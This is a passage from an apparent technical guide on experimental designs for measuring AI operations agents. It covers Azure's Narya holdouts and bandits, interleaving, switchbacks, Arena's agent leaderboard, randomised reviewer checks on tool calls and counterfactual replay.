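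Narya therefore chose at random among several plans. Depending on the type of predicted failure, these could include the old plan, a version that returned the node to service after a waiting period, a "soft reboot" that reloads the node's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, and doing nothing. Doing nothing was the baseline for measuring whether predicting and acting on a failure had any benefit. Each choice was judged by the number of interruptions to virtual machines on the node and on any nodes that received its machines, so a plan gained no advantage from moving interruptions to other nodes.

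To assign an action to a node, the software fed the node's identifier and the experiment's name into a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It scaled the number to lie between 0 and 1 and gave each action a segment of that range. A node flagged twice in one experiment so got the same action both times, while a different experiment reshuffled the nodes because its name was different. Narya also ranked its actions by importance and skipped one if another rule had already started a higher-ranked one. Levy and colleagues kept the skipped and overridden cases in the comparison and counted interruptions from the moment of decision.

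In the simplest experiments, Narya assigned each action to an equal share of nodes until one was significantly better, then used that action on every node. Completed experiments took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5, and in two, no action became significantly better. One completed experiment compared the old plan with returning the node to service, for a fault that sometimes clears by itself, and reached significance after 15 days in March 2020. Interruptions fell by 25.2% during the test and by 50.3% once Narya used the better action everywhere, which is about what one would expect if half the nodes had been getting the worse action during the test.

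### Shifting cases towards the better action

A multi-armed bandit reduces this loss by changing the share of cases that gets each action as results arrive. Narya used a version called Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best. If live migration has an estimated 70% chance of beating doing nothing, 70% of flagged nodes get it. In simulations based on production data, the bandit settled on the better action after about 12 days, compared with 31 days for equal shares.

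*Improving on a Lottery* (2025) explains that assignment can favour the better action and still allow learning, as long as it remains random. Narya kept assignment random by giving every action a minimum probability. Levy and colleagues found that exploring in 10% of cases worked best when fewer than 100 nodes a day were flagged, and 5% when more were. They also simulated one experiment without these and other safeguards. In 27% of runs, the bandit settled almost entirely on one action, and in about a fifth of those runs that action was the worst available.

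The tilt makes the size of an effect harder to estimate. *Fair Adaptive Experiments* (2023) warns that if most cases get the beneficial action, too few controls remain for a precise estimate. In the running example, a 5% holdout would need 6.6 months to detect the effect that an even split detects in five weeks. A bandit is a good way to choose actions, but someone who needs a reliable estimate of uplift may be better off with a short experiment at fixed shares.

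### What Narya found

Across nine experiments in March 2020, Levy and colleagues estimated that Narya caused 26.2% fewer interruptions than the old fixed plan would have. Always choosing the best tested action would have caused 35.4% fewer. Both percentages refer to interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets, and the comparison is with the old plan rather than with doing nothing. The 35.4% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best actions using the same results, and an action can look best partly by luck.

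The individual experiments show why Microsoft needed to test in production. In January 2020, after a few promising offline tests, it began testing the soft reboot on nodes that reported disk-controller errors. Narya attempted the reboot on 51 nodes, and every attempt failed because the nodes did not meet some of the preliminary checks. If the true success rate had been even 6%, the chance of 51 straight failures would have been less than 5%. The nodes assigned to this plan had slightly more interruptions than the others, but the difference was not significant.

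Another experiment began the same month on nodes with input/output timeouts, where requests to read or write data had gone unanswered for too long. It compared doing nothing with blocking new virtual machines, migrating the existing ones and later returning the node to service. At first doing nothing seemed slightly better. From late March, intervening was consistently better, and a bandit shifted most nodes to that plan. Levy and colleagues never learned what had changed in the system. They estimated that adapting prevented between 3.7% and 13.9% of interruptions compared with sticking to either action. If Microsoft had ended the experiment in February and adopted the apparent winner everywhere, it would have had no data showing the reversal.

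The baseline can also go out of date. In June and July 2020, a firmware update caused one prediction rule to flag many more nodes, including many that were not about to fail. The old plan was very sensitive to false alarms, so Narya's estimated saving over it jumped. Microsoft would probably have corrected the old plan if it were still in use, so the researchers also published a lower figure that assumed the correction. The same update reduced Narya's real savings in July and August by fixing a driver fault that Narya had been protecting customers from. An operator who compares an agent with last year's procedure should check whether anyone would still follow that procedure today.

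Azure has since absorbed Narya into a larger system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* (Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues) reports that this system became operational in 2024 and further reduced reboots by over 36%. It still uses randomised tests and bandits, and adds contextual bandits, which take each node's features into account when choosing an action. The announcement does not explain what the 36% is relative to or whether any nodes are still left alone, so it is weaker evidence than Narya's figures. Microsoft researchers have also worked on estimating effects without new experiments, including for unhealthy nodes in *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024).

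### Is it acceptable to withhold help?

Many operators will object that a holdout knowingly leaves customers with a broken service the agent could have repaired. One of the 24 forgone recoveries in the example may matter a great deal. In Narya's timeout experiment, a chain of failures on 25 April 2020 caused 106 interruptions on a single node in the do-nothing group. Nobody can tell whether acting would have prevented them, but few operators would want to tell those customers that their node was left alone because it had been picked at random.

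The objection holds only if the action helps, which the holdout is meant to test. Hospitals have run similar tests of automated alerts for kidney injury. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, randomised 2,208 patients and found that alerts led to more treatment but no better outcomes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, reviewed 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse, but not with lower mortality.

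An operator can randomly withhold the action only where its effect is uncertain, and exempt cases where a restart is known to work or a delay could destroy data. The estimate applies only to the cases included. The approach also relies on operators knowing which effects are uncertain. Azure's engineers had tuned the old plan for years, yet for one type of fault the alternative halved the interruptions.

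Delaying the action is often easier to accept than denying it. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an Azure service that reboots unresponsive machines. It can wait between one and ten minutes before rebooting, and the reboot takes around ten minutes or more. In 35% of cases it waited the full ten minutes. If a machine recovered by itself after four minutes in one of those cases, that single case showed what every possible waiting time would have produced. Any wait shorter than four minutes would have led to a needless reboot, and any longer wait would have let the machine recover.

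Using such data, Lécuyer and colleagues trained a policy that chose a waiting time for each machine. It reduced customers' downtime by 25% compared with always waiting ten minutes. To keep learning, the policy still waited the full ten minutes in a random 10% of cases; without those waits, the reduction would have been 26.5%. A delay shows only the recoveries that happen before it ends, so a five-minute delay cannot show how many alerts would clear within thirty minutes if left alone.

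The operator can also compare two actions, such as a restart and an immediate page to an engineer, so that every customer gets some help. This measures only the difference between their effects, so it can show which action is better but not whether either one helps. Some people will still object to the experiment. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes what Meyer and colleagues call the "A/B illusion", in which people oppose a random comparison of two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody. Random assignment is easiest to defend when the company already planned to introduce the agent gradually. Some services must then wait longer than others, and choosing the order at random is at least as fair as any other method.

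Stopping rules limit how long a harmful assignment can last. *Efficient Adaptive Experimental Design for Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2020) combines adaptive assignment with repeated testing, which can provide the same information while exposing fewer subjects to the worse option. The stopping rule must account for the repeated tests, because an operator who checks five times at the ordinary 5% level and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of declaring an effect where none exists. Early results also tend to overstate effects, and Odmark and colleagues found that their small samples had done so roughly threefold. A separate rule should let engineers rescue any withheld case that is doing serious damage, but the case should still be counted in its original group.

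These replies do not answer the objection where the harm could be grave and the benefit of acting is already well established. Operators should exempt those cases and accept having no randomised estimate for them. The objection is much weaker for routine alerts, because continuing to act without evidence can also harm customers. In the earlier example, restarting databases prevented a net 25 recoveries a month. If the holdout revealed this, stopping the restarts would within about a month make up for the 24 recoveries lost to the holdout. However, a holdout sized for the overall effect would have only slightly more than an even chance of finding a significant harm among databases.

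### When the agent changes

A holdout tests one version of an agent on the systems in place at the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials that give people access to AI, recommends fixing the model version during a study and treating the findings as evidence about that configuration. An operations agent's configuration changes whenever someone replaces its model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool.

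Estimates can quickly become outdated. METR's study from early 2025 found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In the later experiment, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks developers probably did speed up, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much. Changes in the surrounding systems also matter. In the Azure reboot data, a policy trained once on the earliest period reduced downtime by 8.6% after a major software upgrade, compared with 15.5% for one trained on complete data from the period just before it.

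A small permanent holdout can reveal such changes, but slowly. If the agent gets a new version every month, it will have gone through three versions before even a 10% holdout can detect a 7-point effect, and the result will be an average over all three.

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst reuse an old trial to evaluate a new version of an agent. For each case in the trial, they check whether any of the policies tested there would have taken the same action as the new version. If one would have, they use its results for the new version. Otherwise, they assume the worst possible outcome for a lower bound on the new version's value and the best possible outcome for an upper bound. They prove that no method can narrow these bounds without further assumptions.

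Suppose the new version of the restart agent leaves all 200 database alerts alone and otherwise behaves as before. The holdout already contains untouched database alerts, of which 35% cleared, and restarted alerts of other kinds, of which 755 in 800 would clear. The new version's value is therefore (70 + 755)/1,000, or 82.5%, and we can calculate it without a new trial. Suppose instead that the new version responds to 150 of the 1,000 alerts by undoing the latest software release, which the old version never did. If 690 of the other 850 clear, the new version's value could be anywhere from 69%, if none of the 150 clear, to 84%, if they all do. The old version's 80% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the old trial which version is better.

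Chen and Oberst designed the method for systems that advise clinicians, whose response may depend on how much they trust the system. They assume that, for the same advice, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes, and that a patient who triggers no alert has the same outcome whichever model is in use. Both assumptions can fail, but a trial that includes two models of differing accuracy can test them on the patients for whom both models gave the same output. Chen and Oberst recommend trialling several models together, partly to allow this test and partly because models that act on different kinds of cases cover more of the actions a later version might take. An operator could include both a cautious and a more active version of the agent in the original experiment.

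They also show in a simulation that a more accurate model is not always the better choice. Their most accurate model raised alerts mainly for patients whom clinicians were already watching, while a less accurate one saved more lives by flagging patients who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. An old uplift estimate therefore may not apply to a new agent, even if the new agent scores better on a diagnostic benchmark.

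When the bounds are too wide, the operator can run a new experiment on only the cases where the versions differ. Nercessian and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated trial of AI models that select women for extra breast cancer screening. The older model had already selected 46.6% of the women whom the new model placed in its highest-risk 5%. Reusing those women's data reduced the required enrolment from 20,392 to 10,889. The reduction depends on how similar the models are, and another pair, trained to predict different things, agreed on only 2.5% of the new model's selections.

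If a new restart agent treats 80% of alerts as before, the same method reduces the number of withheld alerts needed from 344 to about 69. This saves no time at a 10% holdout, because only 20 of the 200 alerts the agent treats differently each month are withheld. Withholding half of those alerts instead would complete the test in about five weeks.

Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for deciding whether old data are still usable. It covers the population, the definition of the outcome, the intervention and how reliably staff carry it out. For software agents, the intervention may be the hardest to check. Two versions of an agent may both log "restart service", but if the new one drains connections first or restarts three servers instead of one, the old results no longer apply to it.

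## Interleaving two policies and switching one on and off

An operator choosing between two policies for an agent may only need to know which is better. The operator can give each policy a random half of the cases, but a small difference can take thousands of cases to detect. Interleaving can take far fewer because it mixes both policies' choices within one session, so they face the same conditions. It fails when one policy's actions affect the other's results. In that case, the operator can run one policy at a time and switch the whole system between them in random order, a design called a switchback.

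### Merging two rankings into one list

Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist, proposed interleaving in the early 2000s as a way to compare search rankings by what users click. Interleaving merges two rankings into a single list, shows it to everyone and records which ranking supplied each result. An ordinary A/B test instead shows one ranking to half the users and the other to the rest.

A widely used version, team-draft interleaving, works like two captains picking teams. Suppose ranking C lists a, b, c, d, e and ranking T lists b, c, a, f, g. In each round, a coin flip decides which ranking goes first, and the software takes each ranking's highest remaining result in turn.

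1. The coin favours C. The software takes a from C and then b from T.
2. The coin favours T. The software takes c from T. That was also C's next result, so it takes d from C instead.
3. The coin favours C. The software takes e from C. T's next result, a, is already on the list, so it takes f.

The user sees a, b, c, d, e, f. Clicks on a, d and e count for C, and clicks on b, c and f count for T. A user who clicks c and f therefore counts as preferring T. The overall result is

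preference for T = (users preferring T − users preferring C) / all users.

If 130 of 10,000 users prefer T, 90 prefer C and the rest show no preference, the result is 0.004. The significance test excludes the users without a preference and compares 130 out of 220 with an even split. If the rankings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to bookings, which are much rarer than clicks. Their software flips the coin once per search and compares the two rankings' next results. If the results differ, they form a competing pair, and the coin decides which appears first. If they are the same, the result goes on the list without counting for either ranking, as c would in the second round above. Each ranking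 is equally likely to get the higher place in every pair, so users who clicked at random would favour neither.

### How much faster it is, and why

Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues estimated the method's statistical efficiency in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, using data from two commercial search engines and a search system for scientific papers. Airbnb later reported that interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic that an A/B test needs for similar statistical power. When Airbnb tested a deliberately bad ranking that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the harm from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity across 10 experiments with a different merging method.

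Part of the gain comes from having the same person judge both rankings, so differences between people, such as whether they intend to travel at all, largely cancel out. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) identifies another source. In an A/B test, people who see the worse ranking may still click on something adequate, which makes the two groups look alike. When the rankings are merged, those people can click on a better result instead. This advantage arises when people stop looking once they find something relevant.

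Because of the same competition, the size of the preference does not measure the size of the improvement. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that team-draft interleaving gives a biased estimate of the difference in click rates. Suppose C lists a, b, c, d, T lists b, c, d, a, and only c is useful. T is better because it puts c second rather than third. But a and b fill the first two places of every merged list, and a coin flip decides which ranking gets credit for c, so the expected result is a tie. Zhang and colleagues argue that moving a listing by one place makes little difference to bookings on Airbnb.

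They also compared 29 interleaved tests with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same rankings. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. Some disagreements may be due to chance, since the A/B estimates are noisy too, but at least one had a clear cause. A new ranking showed somewhat less attractive listings in order to serve a second business goal. People who saw only that ranking booked as often as before. When its listings appeared beside those of the old ranking, people chose the old ranking's more attractive ones, so interleaving showed a significant loss that would not have occurred in normal use.

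Interleaving cannot show whether either policy helps at all, and a test of restarts against immediate pages to an engineer has the same limit. If the share of alerts that clear falls by 1 percentage point with one agent and by 5 with another, an interleaved test favours the first, although the operator should switch off both. If one of the two policies is to do nothing, the test becomes a holdout.

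### Which of an agent's decisions can be interleaved

Interleaving suits work with many small decisions, each with a quick result that the operator can trace to one policy. Diagnosis can meet these conditions when its output is a ranked list. Two agents could each propose likely causes of a fault, and the software could merge their lists for an engineer without showing which agent suggested each cause. The agent that suggested the confirmed cause would get the credit. Security analysts could also work through a merged list of suspicious alerts from two agents.

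An operator can also interleave two policies by running both in the same system and randomly assigning each decision to one of them. This works well for retrying failed file transfers if each retry takes seconds and affects only one file. It works poorly for severe incidents because they are rare, they can last for hours, and an engineer who has read one agent's diagnosis may use it to correct the other agent's repair.

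The method also assumes no interference, meaning that an action on one case does not change the outcome of another. Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding*, give the example of vaccination, where a person's chance of falling ill depends partly on whether the people around them are vaccinated. Software services that share machines can affect each other similarly.

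Suppose two repair agents share a cluster of machines with room for six extra copies of its services, and ten services slow down within an hour. The scaling agent adds two copies of a slow service and leaves them running. The restarting agent starts one fresh copy, moves the traffic to it and shuts down the old one, so it briefly needs room for one extra copy. Assume both methods always work when there is room. Alone, the scaling agent would repair three services and then run out of room, while the restarting agent would repair all ten.

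If the agents take turns and the scaling agent goes first, it fills the cluster on its third turn, when the restarting agent has repaired two services. Neither can repair anything after that, so the scaling agent scores three out of five and the restarting agent two. If the restarting agent goes first, they tie at three each. The interleaved test therefore never favours the restarting agent, even though that agent would repair more than three times as many services if it ran alone.

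Neither more data nor a holdout within the same cluster would correct this error. Services in the holdout could also fail because the agent had taken up the room they needed.

### Switching the whole system

In a switchback, the whole cluster runs under one policy at a time. The operator divides the experiment into periods and randomly chooses which policy runs in each. One of the policies can be "agent off", so a switchback can measure uplift. Agricultural researchers used this design in the 1930s and 1940s, alternating the diets of individual cows to see how diet affected their milk (Hu and Wager, 2022, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*).

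The order of "on" and "off" days should be random because a fixed order can coincide with regular events in the system. If the agent runs on alternate days, a software release every second Wednesday will always fall on an "on" day or always on an "off" day, since 14 is an even number. Randomizing the order within each pair of days breaks this pattern and keeps the numbers of "on" and "off" days equal.

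*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 requests, divided into 20 blocks of 1,000. Every request in a block gets the same fare, so the experiment has only 20 independent assignments. Other conditions, such as heavy rain, can also affect all 1,000 requests in a block.

The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true effect by chance, shows the consequence. If half of the K periods are "on" and the periods are independent, it is approximately

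√[(4/K) × (s² + p(1 − p)/n)],

where n is the number of alerts per period, p is the share that clear, and s is how much the underlying clearance rate varies between periods for reasons unrelated to the agent. Take the service with 1,000 alerts a month, divide the month into 20 periods of 50 alerts, and suppose that s is 5 points.

| Design | Total alerts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 periods of 50 alerts | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
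| 20 periods of 500 alerts | 10,000 | 2.4 points |
| 20 periods with unlimited alerts | Unlimited | 2.2 points |
| 200 periods of 50 alerts | 10,000 | 1.1 points |

Detecting the restart agent's 7-point uplift with 80% probability would take about 39 periods of 50 alerts each, or two months. Splitting individual alerts evenly would take five weeks, so a switchback is worth the extra time only when interference would invalidate the simpler experiment.

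Very short experiments have a stricter limit. Liu and Zhong propose a test that keeps only stretches in which one policy ran throughout. It compares the observed gap between the policies with the gap recalculated for every other possible random assignment of those stretches. With five stretches and both policies equally likely, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible assignments. Swapping every "on" and "off" gives a gap of the same size in the opposite direction, so a two-sided test cannot produce a p-value below 2/32, or about 6%, however many alerts each stretch contains.

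Switching several systems at once provides more periods without lengthening the experiment. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops this approach. A company with ten separate clusters could draw a different schedule for each. The gain is smaller if the same events, such as a network failure, affect all ten.

### Carry-over

Switching more often gives more periods to compare, but it worsens carry-over, in which the policy in one period affects outcomes in the next. Hu and Wager give the example of a ride-hailing company comparing two ways of assigning drivers. A simple rule sends the nearest driver, while a more careful one also keeps drivers where future passengers are likely to need them. Just after a switch to the simple rule, it performs unusually well because drivers are still well placed, and after a switch back, the careful rule performs unusually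 badly because it starts with badly placed drivers. The experiment may then severely understate the benefit of the careful rule.

The usual remedy for carry-over is a washout, which means leaving the start of each period out of the analysis. Hu and Wager assume that carry-over fades exponentially, so that after b minutes at most e<sup>−b/t</sup> of it remains, where a larger t means slower fading. If t is 20 minutes, a one-hour washout leaves no more than 5%. They show that without a washout, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length grows, so halving the error takes an experiment about eight times as long, compared with slightly more than four times as long with a well-chosen washout.

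The operator must choose the length of the washout. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of experiments to find out how long carry-over lasts. Liu and Zhong provide a test that works within a single experiment. The analyst tries longer and longer durations until the test no longer detects any effect of earlier periods. The result is a lower bound, because an experiment with few periods can miss a weak effect. Liu and Zhong also test for anticipation, where people change their behaviour before a switch. Engineers who know the agent will be off overnight might hurry to finish a repair, so it is safer not to announce the schedule.

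A washout period cannot remove the effect of a lasting repair. For example, a wrong setting might cause 20 failures a day until the agent permanently corrects it at midday on the first day it runs.

| Schedule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average "off" day | Average "on" day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Always on | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2.5 |
| Off, on, off, on | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
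| On, off, off, on | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Running the agent throughout would prevent 17.5 failures a day. With the schedule that starts "off", the switchback shows a benefit of only 5 a day, because the third day is free of failures thanks to the agent but counts as an "off" day. With the schedule that starts "on", the agent appears to cause 5 failures a day. Leaving out the first few hours of each day would not help, since the setting stays correct.

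Hu and Wager's analysis excludes effects that persist or build up. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against switchbacks where carry-over is large, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. A switchback may be reasonable for an agent that mainly restarts services. For an agent that corrects settings or rewrites faulty code, it is better to randomise whole clusters and keep each on one policy throughout the experiment.

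### The cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) tested an autonomous controller with a design close to a switchback. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that improve a measured result, here energy use. Every five minutes, the controller chose settings for the equipment that chills water for a building's air conditioning. The two trials took place on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

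The alternative was a rule-based controller from Trane, a building-equipment company that took part in the project. The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover. They compared the controllers during hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand, then averaged the differences, weighted by how much time the building had spent in each set of conditions.

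The learning program used about 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the complex, while keeping to comfort limits about as well. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, which made them harder to beat, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings over an average plant. The comparison measures improvement over existing automation rather than over no control at all.

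Luo and colleagues describe alternating the two controllers daily rather than in random order. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday alternated between the controllers, so the weekly cycle could not favour either one. Three months of data at five-minute intervals contain about 26,000 readings but only about 90 one-day periods. The washout may also have been too short if a building stores heat for longer than two hours. A controller that left the building warm at midnight would then have passed some of its cooling work to the other.

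The program retrained itself every day, so the savings are averages over many versions of it. The savings grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues suggest that better learning, software fixes or cooler autumn weather could explain the growth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Agent Arena

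Arena, which publishes leaderboards of AI models, launched one for agents in June 2026. People bring their own tasks, such as debugging code or researching a question, to its Agent Mode, which chooses the main model at random for each session. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Because the random choice applies to a whole session, this is an ordinary randomised experiment, not interleaving or a switchback.

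Each model's score is its average result minus the average result of an equal mix of all the models. Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of tasks. Their average is 50%, so their scores are +10, 0 and −10. Adding a fourth model that succeeds in 10% of tasks lowers the average to 40% and raises the first three scores to +20, +10 and 0, although those models have not changed. A positive score shows that a model does better than the mix, but not whether people do better with an agent than without one.

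At launch, the leaderboard combined five measures: whether users marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained, whether the agent fixed mistakes after a correction, how quickly it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that do not exist. Two of these measures could make the comparison unfair even though the experiment was randomised, because the model influences which cases they count. The correction measure counted only the moments after a user had corrected the agent, and the recovery measure counted only sessions in which a command had failed.

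Suppose one model makes an error in 10% of sessions and recovers from half of them, while another makes an error in 40% and recovers from three-quarters. The second model has the better recovery rate, but it leaves an error unresolved in 10% of sessions, compared with 5% for the first. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the company corrected both measures in September and October 2026. The correction measure now covers every turn that Arena can judge, and the recovery measure now counts failures per command. Arena updated its definitions again in November.

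Arena's chat leaderboards come closer to interleaving, because a user compares two models' answers to the same message. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into such comparisons. It found that users were more likely to vote for the answer on the left, and for a model from the same maker as the model used earlier in the conversation. The second bias is a form of carry-over, and it arose even though Arena had chosen the two competing models at random. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them when it converts votes into scores.

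## Testing a single decision inside an agent's run

Holdouts, interleaving and switchbacks compare whole cases or whole policies. But an agent may take dozens of steps in one case, so an operator who learns that the agent raises the clearance rate by 7 points still doesn't know which steps were responsible. To find out, the operator can randomise individual steps while the agent works, or return to a finished run, change one step and let the agent continue from there.

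### A coin flip at every tool call

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied an AI reviewer that checks another agent's work. One of their experiments used τ-bench Retail, a set of test tasks in which a customer-service agent handles orders for simulated customers. The agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to look up a customer or cancel an order.

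Each time the customer-service agent proposes a tool call, the software records the proposal and everything that has happened so far, then flips a coin. On tails, the call runs without review. On heads, the reviewer reads the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed call. It can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer, but it can't look anything up in the store's database. The experiment measures whether the reviewer helps, and the customer-service agent is part of the system that the reviewer acts on.

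The design builds on micro-randomised trials, which health researchers developed for phone apps that offer support at particular moments. Such a trial might randomise, several times a day, whether the app suggests a walk. Randomising every eligible decision, rather than each case once as in a holdout, lets a single set of runs provide evidence about many kinds of decision.

### Three effects of a review

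The effect of reviewing one call depends on what happens to the later calls. Let Y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, let h be everything recorded up to the proposed call, and let π be the policy that decides on later reviews. The effect is then

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h],

where Y(1; π) is the outcome with a review now and Y(0; π) is the outcome without one. Sawarni and colleagues average this over all calls of some kind G, such as order cancellations. They write τ(G; g) for the average when coin flips decide the later reviews, and τ(G; 0) for the average when no later call gets a review. They also define a policy gain,

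Δ(G) = V(π<sub>G</sub>) − V(π<sub>0</sub>),

where V is the average outcome under a policy, π<sub>G</sub> reviews every call of kind G throughout the run, and π<sub>0</sub> never reviews anything.

Suppose every run contains three order changes. Without reviews, 60% of runs succeed. One review, at any of the three changes, raises this to 80%, and further reviews add nothing.

| Effect | What it compares | Size in the example |
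|---|---|---|
| τ(G; g) | Reviewing this call or not, with coin flips for later calls | 5 points |
| τ(G; 0) | Reviewing this call or not, with no later reviews | 11.7 points on average |
| Δ(G) | Reviewing all three calls or none | 20 points |

When a coin flip decides whether each call is reviewed, a review matters only if neither of the other two calls gets one. This happens a quarter of the time, so each review is worth 5 points on average. The three effects add up to 15 points, although reviewing all three calls gains 20. If there are no later reviews, the first review is worth 20 points, the second 10 and the third 5, because a coin flip may already have triggered an earlier one. These add up to 35 points. Neither sum matches the 20-point gain because each review's effect depends on which other calls are reviewed. A review can also change how many calls follow, since a corrected call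 may finish the job early.

The coin flips make τ(G; g) easy to estimate. An analyst could simply compare success rates after reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind. To reduce noise, Sawarni and colleagues also predict each run's chance of success with a review (m<sub>1</sub>) and without one (m<sub>0</sub>), and then correct the predictions using the actual outcome. With a fair coin, each call gets the score

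m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub> + 2(Y − m<sub>1</sub>) if reviewed, or m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub> − 2(Y − m<sub>0</sub>) if not.

Suppose the predictions are 0.7 and 0.6, but the true rates are 0.8 and 0.6. Reviewed calls then score 0.3 on average and unreviewed calls score 0.1. The average of the two is 0.2, which is the true effect even though one prediction was wrong.

The other two effects are harder to estimate because few randomised runs follow the policy of interest. In a run with ten proposed calls, each reviewed or not on a coin flip, the chance that none is reviewed is 1 in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a structural nested mean model, which assumes that a review's effect depends in a simple additive way on recorded features, such as the proposed tool and any earlier errors. They take each run's actual outcome, subtract the estimated effect of each review that the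 policy doesn't call for, and add the estimated effect of each review that it calls for but that didn't happen. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating one policy's performance from data collected under another. If the model leaves out a feature that matters, the estimate may be wrong no matter how many runs there are.

### Which reviews helped

Sawarni and colleagues collected 2,280 randomised runs in τ-bench Retail with an agent based on GPT-5 nano, a small model. The estimated effect of reviews was positive both for calls that read information and for calls that changed records. Among individual tools, the confidence intervals were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items but included zero for changing payments. With a second agent, based on Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimated effect was close to zero across all reading calls but positive for calls that fetched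 account details.

The researchers then tested the modelling assumptions. They used the 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the gain from each of nine policies, such as reviewing every order-details call and nothing else. They also ran each policy directly 456 times. Both methods found positive gains for all nine policies, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% confidence interval. The direct tests took 4,104 runs, while the randomised runs could also be used to assess other policies.

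This supports the model, but there were too few direct runs to reveal small errors. If the never-review policy also had 456 runs and about half of all runs succeeded, each direct estimate would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The check also covers only one agent on one set of tasks.

In ToolSandbox, where an agent operates a simulated phone, the outcome was a score that gives partial credit for incomplete tasks. Reviewing calls to the time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). One of these tools converts a date and time into a timestamp, a single number that computers use to represent a moment. Reviewing calls to that tool alone raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

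Sawarni and colleagues reported intervals for 49 overlapping groups of calls. The intervals are pointwise, meaning that they are not adjusted for the number of estimates. If reviews had no effect, about two or three of the 49 intervals would still be expected to exclude zero. A standard correction for 49 comparisons would widen the timestamp interval to between about −2.7 and 16.5, which includes zero, so the result is weak evidence for having the reviewer check only timestamps. The researchers recommend using such results to choose what to test next in a separate experiment.

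They also note that they tested relatively small models on tasks that the strongest models may find easy. A reviewer may have less to correct when the agent is more capable. The measured outcomes leave out the cost and delay of reviewing, and a two-minute review could matter a great deal during an outage. The method also assumes that runs don't affect each other, but agents operating the same live service could easily interfere with one another.

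### Replaying a run with one step changed

Random reviews show the average effect of a kind of decision. To learn whether a single step determined the outcome of a run, a developer can use counterfactual replay. The software restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent and its surroundings from just before the step. From that checkpoint, it runs the agent to the end several times with the original action and several times with the step removed or replaced. The developer then compares how often each version succeeds.

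Replay can therefore reveal both potential outcomes of a single case. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. They gave the agent outdated or incomplete information, then split the run in two. The agent received a fresh description of its surroundings in one branch and continued without one in the other. The model always produced the most probable next words, so each branch had only one possible outcome.

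The researchers could then count rescues, where the fresh description turned failure into success, and harms, where it turned success into failure. Replay measures both rates, whereas an experiment on the thousand alerts described earlier would measure only the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

Xiao and colleagues used the paired outcomes to train a policy that decides when to refresh the agent's information. The policy predicts the chance of success with and without a refresh, because detecting an error doesn't show that a refresh will help. In 300 test runs, covering 75 new tasks under four conditions, it raised the number of successful runs from 211 (70.33%) to 220 (73.33%). It never interrupted a run in which the agent already had correct information.

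Most agents choose their actions partly at random, so a failed run might succeed on a second attempt even if nobody changed anything. One rerun of each version therefore isn't enough. To account for this randomness, *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each replacement action with a placebo, which is the agent's original action replayed from the same point by the same procedure.

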